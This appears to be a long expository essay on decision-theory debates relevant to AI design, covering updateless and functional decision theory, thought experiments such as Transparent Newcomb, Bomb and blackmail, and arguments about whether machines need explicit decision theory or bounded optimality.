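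Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of agents, answered in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He argued that UDT, which he considers a clearer example than FDT, gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value under the agent's own prior. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who initially believes she prefers avocado sandwiches would still have to order avocado after finding that she likes hummus better.

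But the objection doesn't account for policies that respond to evidence. Suppose her prior gives a 70% chance that she will prefer avocado, and that a sandwich is worth 1 if it is her favourite and 0 otherwise. Always ordering avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while ordering whichever she turns out to prefer has a value of 1. So under UDT, she orders hummus once she knows she prefers it. Demski notes that the best policy in such a case is to act on the new information in the ordinary way. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when her response to one observation affects what happens in other possible situations, for example because someone predicts that response.

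### How to put an agent into a problem

In a later essay, Demski goes further than Greene and argues that people who see UDT and its rivals as answers to different questions have misunderstood what a decision problem is. He describes three stances toward decision theory. From the advice stance, decision theory is advice on what to do for someone with given beliefs and options. From the design stance, a way of deciding is something to test on a problem. From the naturalist stance, an agent is something found in the world, like an animal, and its decisions are facts about it. These stances correspond roughly to theories of actions, policies and agents, but Demski treats them as three perspectives on one subject.

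The advice stance suggests that a problem consists of a *subjective state* (the agent's probabilities and utilities, with causal information if her theory needs it) and a set of available actions. Demski calls this a *decision-point* and reserves *decision problem* for something larger:

decision procedure: decision-point → action

decision problem: decision procedure → (world, utility)

A decision problem, then, is a function that takes in a decision procedure and returns a record of what happened and a score. It may involve chance. It can call the procedure several times, at real or imagined decision-points, but it has no access to the procedure's source code. Drescher's transparent problem becomes:

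1. Ask the procedure what it would do on seeing both boxes full.
2. If the answer is "take only B", put $1,000,000 in box B with probability 0.99. Otherwise do so with probability 0.01.
3. Show the procedure the actual boxes and let it choose.
4. Return what happened and how much money the agent received.

Any procedure can go through these steps, including one based on CDT.

The smoking lesion problem is different. Suppose the procedure is given the statistics that 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of those who refrain do. Agents who apply CDT all smoke regardless, so they have the lesion only as often as the whole population does. The statistics are therefore false for them, and an agent who knows that she follows CDT can work this out. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put CDT into the problem.

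One could try to rescue the correlation by letting the lesion influence the choice, for example by producing a craving, so that agents with the lesion face a different decision-point. But an agent who notices the craving already has the evidence about her lesion, and whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence. Some philosophers use this point, known as the "tickle defence", to argue that EDT also recommends smoking.

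Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs supplied to the procedure match what happens when it is used. Transparent Newcomb passes this test and Smoking Lesion fails it, at least for CDT. This requirement is close to Greene's demand for accurate beliefs, but Demski and Greene treat Smoking Lesion differently. Greene stipulates that the lesion develops independently of anyone's decision theory. Refraining therefore prevents only the pleasure of smoking, which Greene counts as a failure of refraining. Demski doubts that a rule should be faulted for its performance in a situation its users could never be in.

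One reader of the essay had the opposite intuition, arguing that an imperfect correlation between smoking and cancer leaves an agent some room to choose, whereas a perfect predictor makes it impossible to see a full box and take both boxes. The objection is fair against a perfect predictor but has less force against one who errs 1% of the time, since every combination of contents and choice can then occur.

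Another reader pointed out that the recommended policy depends on what the predictor looks at. In Demski's telling, the agent sees an empty box, and under UDT she should leave the $1,000 anyway. That would be a mistake in Drescher's version, where the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing a full box. Demski's advice is right if the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing an *empty* box. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 when the box is empty and take both boxes when it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. She sees an empty box and $1,000 in both versions, so the decision-point is the same and the difference appears only in the larger function.

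Demski gives two definitions of calibration, because a predictor may ask about an observation that never occurs. The looser one, *observation calibration*, permits this. The stricter one, *subjective-state calibration*, requires an agent who believes she sees a full box to assign the right probability to existing only in the predictor's imagination. Suppose she thinks this is 50% likely and cares about the money the real agent will get. If she is imaginary, choosing one box raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. She can then justify leaving the $1,000 on ordinary causal grounds. The stricter definition therefore suits agents who update on what they observe, while the looser one favours UDT.

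Demski prefers the looser definition because it seems to cover more problems, although he thinks the two might be equally expressive. If we accept it and judge a procedure by its average performance, then UDT is optimal and one-boxing is better in Transparent Newcomb. We can then no longer defend CDT by saying that it answers a different question. But someone who thinks of decision theory purely as advice can still reject the average-performance standard, and say that an average over situations she isn't in has no bearing on what she should do now.

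Demski answers with the naturalist stance. The parts of an animal serve a common purpose. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. A single agent's decisions also belong together in this way, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. An agent who takes both boxes whenever she sees them full gains $1,000 on those occasions, but she rarely sees a full box because the predictor foresees her choice. Demski suggests that a procedure sets an agent's decisions against one another if another procedure would be better by the standards of some of the first procedure's decision-points and worse by the standards of none.

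Demski allows that an agent need not be updateless if she cares only about the world she is actually in and treats the way a coin landed as part of what determines her values. She can then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without inconsistency. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out this part, and it somewhat weakens his case against his opponents, since a defender of CDT could describe herself as such an agent.

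UDT also has a drawback that Demski acknowledges. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point, but UDT needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. For each observation-calibrated problem there is a UDT procedure that does best, but no single UDT procedure does best on all of them. Real agents don't come with an obvious prior, and it is unclear which mathematical truths a prior should already include. The drawback is minor for designs that have a prior built in, such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It is more serious when an agent's concepts change as it learns, because its original prior may not describe the possibilities it now considers.

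Calibration is an idealisation. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a decision theory should also advise people who are somewhat irrational, especially in their beliefs about themselves. Demski replies that designers don't introduce flaws on purpose, but he grants that real agents are often badly mistaken. He would eventually like to replace calibration with conditions under which an agent can learn the truth.

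### Bomb

MacAskill designed his Bomb case to show what goes wrong when we judge choices by a policy's average results. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she can gain nothing later from a reputation or a habit.

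One commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor imagined the agent would see. If the predictor asked what she would do on seeing *no* bomb, she would take Left, so the predictor could put a bomb there only by mistake. Under UDT she should then take Right, as everyone else says she should. Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent will do on seeing a bomb in Left.

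Let D be the dollar equivalent of burning to death. The calculation from the prior compares two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb:

- take Left: an expected loss of D × 10⁻²⁴
- take Right: an expected loss of almost exactly $100

If D is a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of a trillionth of a dollar, and it is the better policy as long as D is below $10²⁶. At the moment of choice, however, the agent can see the bomb, so taking Left costs her D for certain and taking Right costs $100. Under CDT and EDT she should take Right, while under FDT and UDT she should take Left and burn.

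MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends in their own problem cases. His objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. Garfinkel calls his own version "Don't Make Things Worse". Both principles are hard to deny when one imagines standing in front of the boxes.

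Demski replied that a decision problem should always be stated with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction". In Bomb, the predictor's failure rate is part of the story, so the story implies that other outcomes were possible. An agent who would take Left has only one chance in a trillion trillion of seeing the bomb. Demski compares her to a gambler who takes a bet with a trillion trillion to one odds in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. If MacAskill had said only that Left is terrible and Right costs $100, UDT would treat it as a different problem and recommend Right.

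Calibration alone isn't enough to dismiss the case, because the predictor can fail, and a person who takes Left can then face the bomb with accurate beliefs. Demski also needs the claim that a choice's merit depends on how well the policy behind it performs on average, which MacAskill rejects. The gambler comparison is also imperfect, because the gambler can no longer withdraw her bet, while the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live.

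Bensinger argued that a general policy of never making things worse does make things worse, because it leads agents to face bombs and empty boxes far more often, and that a follower of CDT would gladly give up the policy in advance. Garfinkel replied, as before, that self-effacement is only a minor defect. Another participant noted that no criterion can both avoid self-effacement and forbid people to make things worse, just as no voting system has every desirable property, and wondered whether any criterion is correct. Garfinkel thought it more natural to give up one of the two demands.

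### Two ways of comparing agents

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He denies that FDT agents simply do better than CDT agents, because the result depends on whether one compares agents in the same situation or also considers which situations each kind of agent tends to face.

His main example is blackmail. Suppose that exposure would cost the victim $100,000, that the blackmailer demands $10,000, and that he targets only people he predicts will pay, with an error rate of 1%. Among people who are blackmailed, those who pay lose $10,000 and those who refuse lose $100,000. Among everyone the blackmailer might have targeted, those who would pay lose 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 on average, and those who would refuse lose 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000. The first comparison favours CDT and the second favours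 FDT.

The same reversal occurs in Transparent Newcomb. Whether agents see a million dollars in box B or an empty box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take only box B. FDT's lead in the table comes entirely from its followers seeing a full box more often.

Even the second comparison doesn't always favour refusing to pay. Schwarz also considers a blackmailer who asks for only $1. With the other figures unchanged, people who would refuse still lose $1,000 on average, while those who would pay lose 99 cents. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than about one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, so FDT does recommend refusing. Schwarz thinks a person would be insane to accept ruin to save a dollar, but admits he can't prove this from premises that both sides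 share.

In a January 2019 comment, he said he prefers to judge a theory by whether it gives good results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. He conceded that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that he couldn't show that his own test was the right one. His test is almost the exact opposite of Demski's, since Demski holds that a problem without a history is incomplete. Comparing how much money agents make can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which agents' money to count.

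Schwarz also suggests that a designer who wants agents to resist blackmail could change what they care about instead of their decision theory. If the victim's pride made defiance worth more than $90,000 to her, refusing would be the best act under CDT, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. His proposal works if the designer is free to choose the machine's goals, but a designer who has to serve a client's existing goals can't add pride to them without changing the machine's purpose.

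Wolfgang Schwarz's Procreation case shows how FDT differs from the success-first view. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. He then fares worse than a CDT agent in the same position. Greene's method doesn't lead to this result, because an experiment on decision theories begins when the agent can adopt one, and by then the father has already chosen. Greene likewise says that if a Newcomb predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, an experiment on the case would test whatever produced the agent and not the agent's own rationality. Procreation is therefore an objection to FDT, but one that someone who judges theories by the effects of adopting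 them can accept.

### Causal reasoning about policies

FDT has another difficulty, which Schwarz considers serious. Its followers have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what else would be true if it did. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary proposition that could have been true.

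Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a theory along similar lines. Barnett accepts CDT's view that causal dependence is what matters but thinks CDT gets predictors and simulations wrong. The thesis represents decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. CDT evaluates an act by setting its value by hand, cutting it off from its own causes, and following the arrows forward. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so changing the act does not change the prediction.

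Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory* (PCDT) evaluates policies instead. A predictor or simulation responds to how the agent would act, so changing the policy also changes the prediction, and PCDT favors one-boxing. The agent still smokes in the lesion case because her policy doesn't cause the lesion.

The drawback of PCDT is that its followers disregard some of what they observe. Barnett argues that this is unavoidable if predictions are to matter, and that it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give assurances that others can rely on. For example, a hitchhiker who disregards the news that he is already safe in town will pay his driver. Barnett also has to explain what a policy is and where it is located in time, since in a causal theory it can influence only what comes later. Greene raised the same difficulty for Meacham's theory.

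Barnett writes about AI throughout the introduction, but treats the question of which theory to program into a machine as separate from the thesis's own question about ideal rationality. An engineer may ignore a problem that her machine will never face in practice, but Barnett thinks an account of ideal rationality must give the right answer even in such cases.

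## The case for explicit decision theory, in the builder or in the machine

Some researchers think that an engineer needs an account of ideal rationality even if her machine never faces the cases on which decision theories disagree, such as Newcomb's problem. Otherwise, they argue, she can't tell whether her design makes good decisions or has just been lucky so far. Others want the machine itself to calculate with probabilities and utilities as it runs. These are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. An engineer could use decision theory to choose a machine that doesn't use it. She could also build in an expected-utility calculation without having any view about Newcomb's problem.

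### An ideal for builders to approximate

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) contains the best-known argument that builders need a theory. It concerns AI systems more capable than people, for which one bad decision at a critical moment could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein argue that tests can't give a builder enough confidence in such a system, because the system may later face situations she never imagined.

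They illustrate this with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) to produce an oscillating circuit. In a simulation, the algorithm would have evolved an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test but presumably would have stopped working in a room without computers.

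Soares and Fallenstein argue that to trust a system in unforeseen cases, the builder has to understand why its way of deciding leads to good decisions, which requires knowing what a good decision is. They want a formal procedure that takes a description of any environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the agent's best action. Nobody could run this procedure, but practical systems could approximate it. Similarly, a chess programmer can define perfect play as a search through every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, but she can judge a shorter one by what it leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein think that someone who can't say what finding the best decision would mean in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice.

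The radio is good evidence that tests can mislead, but a theory of decisions wouldn't have predicted it, since the surprise came from the electronics. Their Evidential Blackmail problem suits their purposes better, because the fault lies in the decision rule. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks the AI for $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and he predicts it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts it will refuse. His message explains all of this.

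An AI that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is one and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on the scandal. Its willingness to pay is also what brings the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal. Before the researcher looks into the matter, the expected losses are:

- an AI that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
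- an AI that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Such an AI might trade well for years and pass every ordinary test, because the flaw does no harm until someone sends the message. An AI using CDT would refuse to pay, but Soares and Fallenstein describe another case in which CDT is the theory that leads the AI to pay. In that case, a blackmailer releases a computer virus only after becoming confident that the AI will pay to stop it.

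### What would happen if the agent acted differently

The ideal procedure seems to be to calculate the expected utility of each available action and pick the best. This is hard to specify for a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, because the program will take exactly one action. To evaluate any of the others, the procedure needs a *counterfactual*, an account of what would happen if the program did something it will not do.

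In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger quotes Soares's framing of the problem. Let f be the function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an action for which f is high, and choosing the right version of the "if" requires decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, f is higher for taking one box under EDT and FDT, but higher for taking both under CDT. A faster computer would find the maximum of either function sooner, but it wouldn't help the builder decide which function to give it.

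Soares and Fallenstein find that every existing account of what would happen if an agent took a given action is incomplete. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent conditions on taking the action. If it is certain that it won't, that event has probability zero and the calculation is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a delivery robot is almost sure it will take the long route, and knows it would take the short one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its processor. The robot gains 5 units by taking the short route and loses 100 if its processor is damaged. Conditional on taking the short route, it expects to be 95 units worse off, so it takes the long route, which confirms its belief that it would.

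CDT requires the agent to evaluate each option by imagining its action changed to that option. But an accurate description of a computer would list a large number of transistors and no single item called "the action". If some choices take so much computation that they can overheat the machine, a model that treats the action as a single unit may leave that out. Even a builder who is content with CDT therefore has to decide exactly what the machine should imagine changing.

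A follower of UDT imagines its algorithm's output changing in the same way everywhere the algorithm runs. To do this, it must recognise the algorithm even when the code is disguised or written in another programming language. It also needs to know how that change would affect an opponent who copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

One formal version of UDT avoids the search for copies. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to the outcome, and chooses the first policy it finds such a proof for. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the payoff would be 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". One can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium". Since anything follows from a falsehood, one can also prove that if it outputs "Medium", the payoff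 is 3. The procedure may therefore identify "Medium" as the program's best policy.

The error can't arise when the procedure evaluates itself, because the procedure would then choose "Medium" and contradict the proof that it doesn't. But the procedure still needs an unlimited ability to find proofs, and it has trouble with chance events. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory account of counterfactuals exists yet, so they still hope to find the ideal that they want builders to approximate.

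It is less clear that the builder needs explicit decision theory. If she is choosing between a program that outputs "High" and one that outputs "Low", she can imagine installing either one without contradiction. One reader of Bensinger's post similarly suggested that decision theory may be useful only from the agent's own perspective. Someone designing a program can reason about algorithms directly, and the idea of a "decision" may no longer be the right tool once other agents respond to the algorithm.

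This reply is convincing when the builder has a short list of finished programs. But if the machine will plan for itself, the builder writes code that evaluates options instead of writing out the machine's choices, and that code will contain some version of the "if" whether or not she has thought about it. Soares and Fallenstein's argument therefore matters much more for machines that compare their options as they run than for machines with a fixed set of responses.

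### What the research is for

Bensinger says that MIRI studies decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, not because it wants to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He grants that someone who knew no probability theory might build a machine that reasons well about probabilities through trial and error, as evolution did with humans. But the builder would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which kinds of design were promising or how safe they would be, or to trace faults to their causes.

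Bensinger also quotes a comparison with rockets. Designing one looks nothing like discovering the law of gravitation, but it goes much better if the designer knows the law. The comparison depends on there being a similar law of decision-making to discover. Rockets are also a technology in which the theory came first. Steam engines ran for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824, and their builders learned from failures along the way. The rocket is the better comparison if builders of advanced AI can't safely learn from failures, which is what Soares and Fallenstein fear.

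Wei Dai has broader aims. He hopes the research will show something about the nature of rationality and philosophy and help with puzzles such as free will. He also wants to understand how AI could go wrong because of a flawed decision procedure, whether people build it into the AI or the AI builds it into something else. Bensinger gives this last aim less weight, and told Garfinkel that the main reason for the research had never been a fear that people would mistakenly build CDT into an AI. Bensinger regards the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT mostly as symptoms of a deeper confusion, while Dai also worries that other agents could exploit such flaws.

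UDT itself may have flaws of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9, confident that it will foresee this and write 1. It does, so she gets $9 and the agent gets only $1, even though it is the better predictor.

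Dai doubts that human researchers will settle decision theory in the foreseeable future. To verify that an AI has no decision-theoretic flaws, they would need to define such a flaw, and the definition could itself be flawed. He therefore thinks that an AI would still need to be able to find and correct its own mistakes. But a builder can use an unfinished theory to check for particular problems. If she knows about Evidential Blackmail, she can check whether her machine would pay, even if she has no general account of what the best decision is.

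### Correct reasoning that nobody designed

Bensinger conceded to Garfinkel that an AI may come to reason correctly without being designed to, which narrows the dispute. He required that the system be safe and reliable, and that its safety-relevant properties stay visible. He explained that FDT is "functional" because it concerns what an agent does, regardless of how the agent arrives at it. A follower of FDT could therefore cooperate with a machine that makes the right choices by completely different computations.

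Someone who just wants agents that act well could agree with nearly all of this. Neither side insists on a decision rule in the machine's code. They can still disagree about whether the builder needs a theory to know that the machine acts well.

A machine might make excellent choices in every case its builders try and still fail the visibility condition, because they can't see what produces the choices. Builders need to check the machine, so if explicit reasoning is easier to inspect, they have a reason to prefer it even if an opaque machine would choose equally well.

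### Beliefs and preferences in separate places

Engineers argued for explicit reasoning inside machines well before the debate about UDT. In 1988, Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed what decision theory could offer to expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field, in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, their 1991 adaptation of the survey for a wider audience, describes the strategy as "divide and conquer". An expert who finds it hard to judge which decision is best may find it easier to judge how likely each event is and how much each outcome matters. The machine can then combine these judgements into a recommendation.

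Henrion and colleagues represent a problem with an *influence diagram*, a network with separate nodes for decisions, uncertain facts and values. In their example, a patient with heart disease must decide whether to have an artery scan and bypass surgery. The uncertain facts include the extent of the disease and whether he will have a heart attack. The value node combines the length of his life, its quality and the cost of treatment. Because probabilities and values are separate, an engineer can change one without changing the other, such as by updating the risk of surgery after a new study or giving cost less weight for a patient who cares less about it. A doctor can also see which assumption a recommendation depends on, which Henrion and colleagues consider more useful than the recommendation itself.

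Their main contrast is with rule-based systems. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, gave each rule a number for how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. It didn't represent how common each infection was, so in effect it treated them all as equally common. Henrion and colleagues point out that this can matter a great deal, for example with mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease, which can look similar in a lymph node biopsy. Suppose mononucleosis is 100 times as common, but a certain finding is 10 times as likely in a patient with Hodgkin's. A patient with the finding is still 10 times as likely to have mononucleosis, but a program that ignored prevalence would favour Hodgkin's.

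Rules for diagnosing a disease from a symptom also go out of date when an epidemic makes the disease more common. The probability that the disease causes the symptom usually stays the same, so a program that stores it separately from the disease's prevalence needs only a new prevalence figure.

Early results gave some support to the explicit approach. In the 1970s, de Dombal and colleagues built a probabilistic program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that was right in over 90% of cases, while expert physicians were right in 65% to 80%. But the general method needs too many probabilities to be practical for large problems. With 10 possible diseases, which a patient can have in any combination, and 10 possible findings, the links between diseases and findings alone require 2¹⁰ × (2¹⁰ − 1) probabilities, or more than a million. Early programs cut the total to 109 by assuming that each patient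 had only one disease and that, given the disease, the findings were independent, but critics thought these assumptions too crude. Influence diagrams were meant as a compromise, in which the expert states which facts depend on which and the machine needs only the probabilities for those dependencies.

### A goal that changes overnight

A small example shows the value of keeping beliefs and preferences separate. Each morning, a controller on a farm reads the soil moisture and the weather forecast, then either waters a field or waits. The farmer values the crop at 100 units. Watering prevents its loss but uses water she values at 10 units, so the controller should water whenever the risk of loss is above 10%. One evening she hears of a drought and raises the value of the same water to 40 units. From the next morning, the controller should water only if the risk is above 40%.

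The table gives the best responses before and after this change. The last column shows the best responses if she had instead kept the original value and planted a hardier seed that cuts every risk to a quarter of its size.

| Soil and forecast | Risk without watering | Water valued at 10 | Water valued at 40 | Hardier seed, water valued at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, no rain | 90% | water | water | water |
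| dry, rain | 30% | water | wait | wait |
| moist, no rain | 20% | water | wait | wait |
| moist, rain | 2% | wait | wait | wait |

As with the delivery robot, a controller that calculates needs only one new number. In a stored list, two responses have to change, but the list doesn't show which ones, because the entry is "water" for both a 90% risk and a 20% risk.

The last two columns are identical, so someone who inspected only the stored responses couldn't tell whether the farmer cared more about water or had planted a hardier crop. The difference would matter at the next change. If she did both, the highest risk would be 22.5%, and the controller should never water.

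The calculating controller can also handle some situations its builders didn't list. If the weather service starts to report a 35% chance of rain instead of "rain" or "no rain", a model that relates rainfall to the risk of loss can still produce an answer. But if salt gets into the water supply and the model leaves out water quality, the controller will still calculate that it should irrigate with it. Henrion and colleagues accept that every model is incomplete and see the choice of what to include as the central problem.

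The farmer could instead keep the probabilities on a computer at home, work out a new list of responses there and load it into the controller before morning. She would then have an explicit model to inspect and edit, and the controller would still do no calculation. The benefits of inspection are therefore reasons for someone to keep such a model, but they are reasons for the machine itself to calculate only if conditions change faster than she can send new instructions, or if there are too many situations to list.

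Expert systems were also designed to support human decisions, so a doctor could read the reasons and reject the advice. An independent agent lacks that advantage. And Horvitz acknowledges in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that limited engineering and computing resources can make a full analysis impossible, even for people who want their systems to follow probability and utility theory.

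### Systems that nobody wrote by hand

All these arguments depend on someone designing the part of the system that makes decisions. In machine learning, engineers choose a network and a way of training it, and the training produces the network's responses. A machine learning researcher who replied to Bensinger's post claimed that UDT has little to do with understanding AlphaGo, which plays Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays a video game. The researcher expected the same of the first powerful AI systems, though with less confidence. An ideal reasoner might not exist, and even if it did, people would have to discover it, understand it in depth and apply it to messy networks before someone built powerful AI by other means.

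Another reader answered that older theories, including CDT, probability theory and game theory, greatly influenced how people learned to build such game-playing systems. The researcher agreed that newer work could have a similar influence if it succeeded, but would be surprised if this happened soon. So they disagree mostly about how fast the theory will progress and how much time there is.

Still, the objection damages Soares and Fallenstein's picture, in which a builder starts from an ideal and designs an approximation. Someone who trains a network can't do this directly. She can use decision theory to test the result, for example by presenting the network with Evidential Blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein began by arguing that tests aren't enough. To get the further confidence they want, she would also need to know how training shapes the way a network evaluates its options, which she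 can't learn from decision theory alone.

The objection is more serious for the claim that explicit machines are easier to inspect and change. An engineer generally can't open a trained network and raise the value of water from 10 to 40, because its beliefs and preferences aren't stored as separate, labelled numbers. The engineer can ask the network to write out its probabilities and utilities, but what it writes may differ from what determines its choice.

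She could instead train a network only to estimate the risk to the crop, and write the comparison with the cost of water herself. This would restore some of the separation, and the farmer could again change the cost overnight. But if the network overstated the risk in dry weather, the effect on the field would be the same as if the farmer undervalued water, and nobody would discover the error by reading the comparison.

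## The case for building agents that act well with no decision theory inside

A farmer can judge an irrigation controller by the crop it saves and the water it uses, whether it calculates risks, follows a list of rules or runs a trained network. On one view of AI design, designers should likewise use decision theory to compare machines by their expected results, and the machine itself can work in any way that makes those results good.

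### A utility function outside the machine

Russell and Subramanian's definitions don't require an agent to contain a utility function. Their utility function scores whole histories of the environment, and they treat it as external to the agent because it states the problem the designer has to solve, though some designs contain a copy. Their definitions are therefore compatible with the view of roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, who think machines can do the right thing without planning or logical reasoning. As long as nobody rewards or punishes the agent for how it decides, calculation is worth including only if the better choices and easier inspection justify the time, energy and hardware it uses.

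On the standard interpretation of decision theory, an agent can follow the theory without ever calculating expected utility. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the theory, interpreted this way, isn't a recipe for deliberation. He quotes Kenny Easwaran's remark that justifications of expected utility generally start with an agent's preferences among acts and derive the probabilities and utilities from them. Suppose a robot prefers 4 hours of battery charge to a coin toss for 10 hours or none, but prefers the toss to 3 hours. If we give no charge a utility of 0 and 10 hours a utility of 1, the toss is worth 0.5, so 4 hours must be worth more than 0.5 and 3 hours less. If the robot's preferences over all such gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can find numbers that fit every one of them, even if the robot doesn't store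 those numbers.

But the derivation needs preferences over many gambles. The farm controller's four responses, for instance, were compatible with two different sets of risks and values. We could describe that controller as maximising expected utility, but we couldn't use that description to predict what it would do in a fifth situation.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that a designer might be aiming for when she sets out to build a rational machine.

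A *perfectly rational* agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

A machine with *calculative rationality* eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Programs that evaluate influence diagrams have this property, and so does a chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game. But the chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so in a tournament it would lose on time.

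An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses the best calculations to carry out before it acts. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind in 1971, under which an agent maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and computation that deliberation uses. But choosing calculations also takes computation. A chess player with time to examine only 5 of 20 promising lines would have 15,504 sets of 5 to compare, and it would be quicker to examine all 20 lines. Simple approximations, such as limits on how far a program looks ahead, work well in practice, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think they are the best available.

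One proposal is *bounded optimality*, which makes the designer responsible for choosing the agent's program. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program its hardware can run. Such a program always exists, because the machine can run only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must be best.

### The best program for a given machine

To apply the definition, the designer specifies a machine M, the environments it might face and a probability for each. The value of a program is then its expected utility:

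V(program, M) = sum over environments of P(environment) × U(history when M runs the program there)

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among those that M can run. The designer doesn't need to add a separate penalty for computation, because each history already includes whatever happened while the machine was computing.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a tournament chess computer that has 8 megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is 2 to the power of about 67 million. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters, though nobody knows which. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure for a task may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

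In simple cases, one can find the best program. If every second of delay costs the same amount, Russell and Subramanian prove that the machine should run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. Suppose a deliberator takes 6 seconds to find an option worth 10, while a fixed rule picks an option worth 7 at once:

- at a cost of 1 per second, the rule earns 7 and the deliberator 10 − 6 = 4
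- at a cost of 0.2 per second, the rule earns 7 and the deliberator 10 − 1.2 = 8.8

They earn the same at a penalty of 0.5 per second. The deliberator finds the better option in both environments, so a test that measured only the quality of its choices would rank it higher even where it earns less.

A deadline changes the answer again. If the designer knows when it will come, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. But suppose it is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that a signal announces it, and that waiting costs nothing. The machine can then run the rule first and keep its answer in reserve:

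- rule alone: 7
- deliberator alone: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- rule, then deliberator: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2

The best of these programs includes some deliberation, but the machine never has to decide whether to deliberate, because the designer has already settled that.

Russell and Subramanian tried this method on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each letter's postcode and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. An existing sorter used a single neural network. Networks that run longer are more accurate, so Russell and Subramanian took 40 networks with different running times and computed the best sequence in which to run them. When the next letter arrives, the sorter acts on the best answer it has so far. At about six letters a minute, the sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

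The sorter itself doesn't work out how likely a letter is to arrive or how bad it would be to misdirect one. Russell and Subramanian used those quantities when they arranged the networks. They also assumed a formula for how accuracy improves with running time, so the 7% is better evidence for the method than for how a real sorter would perform.

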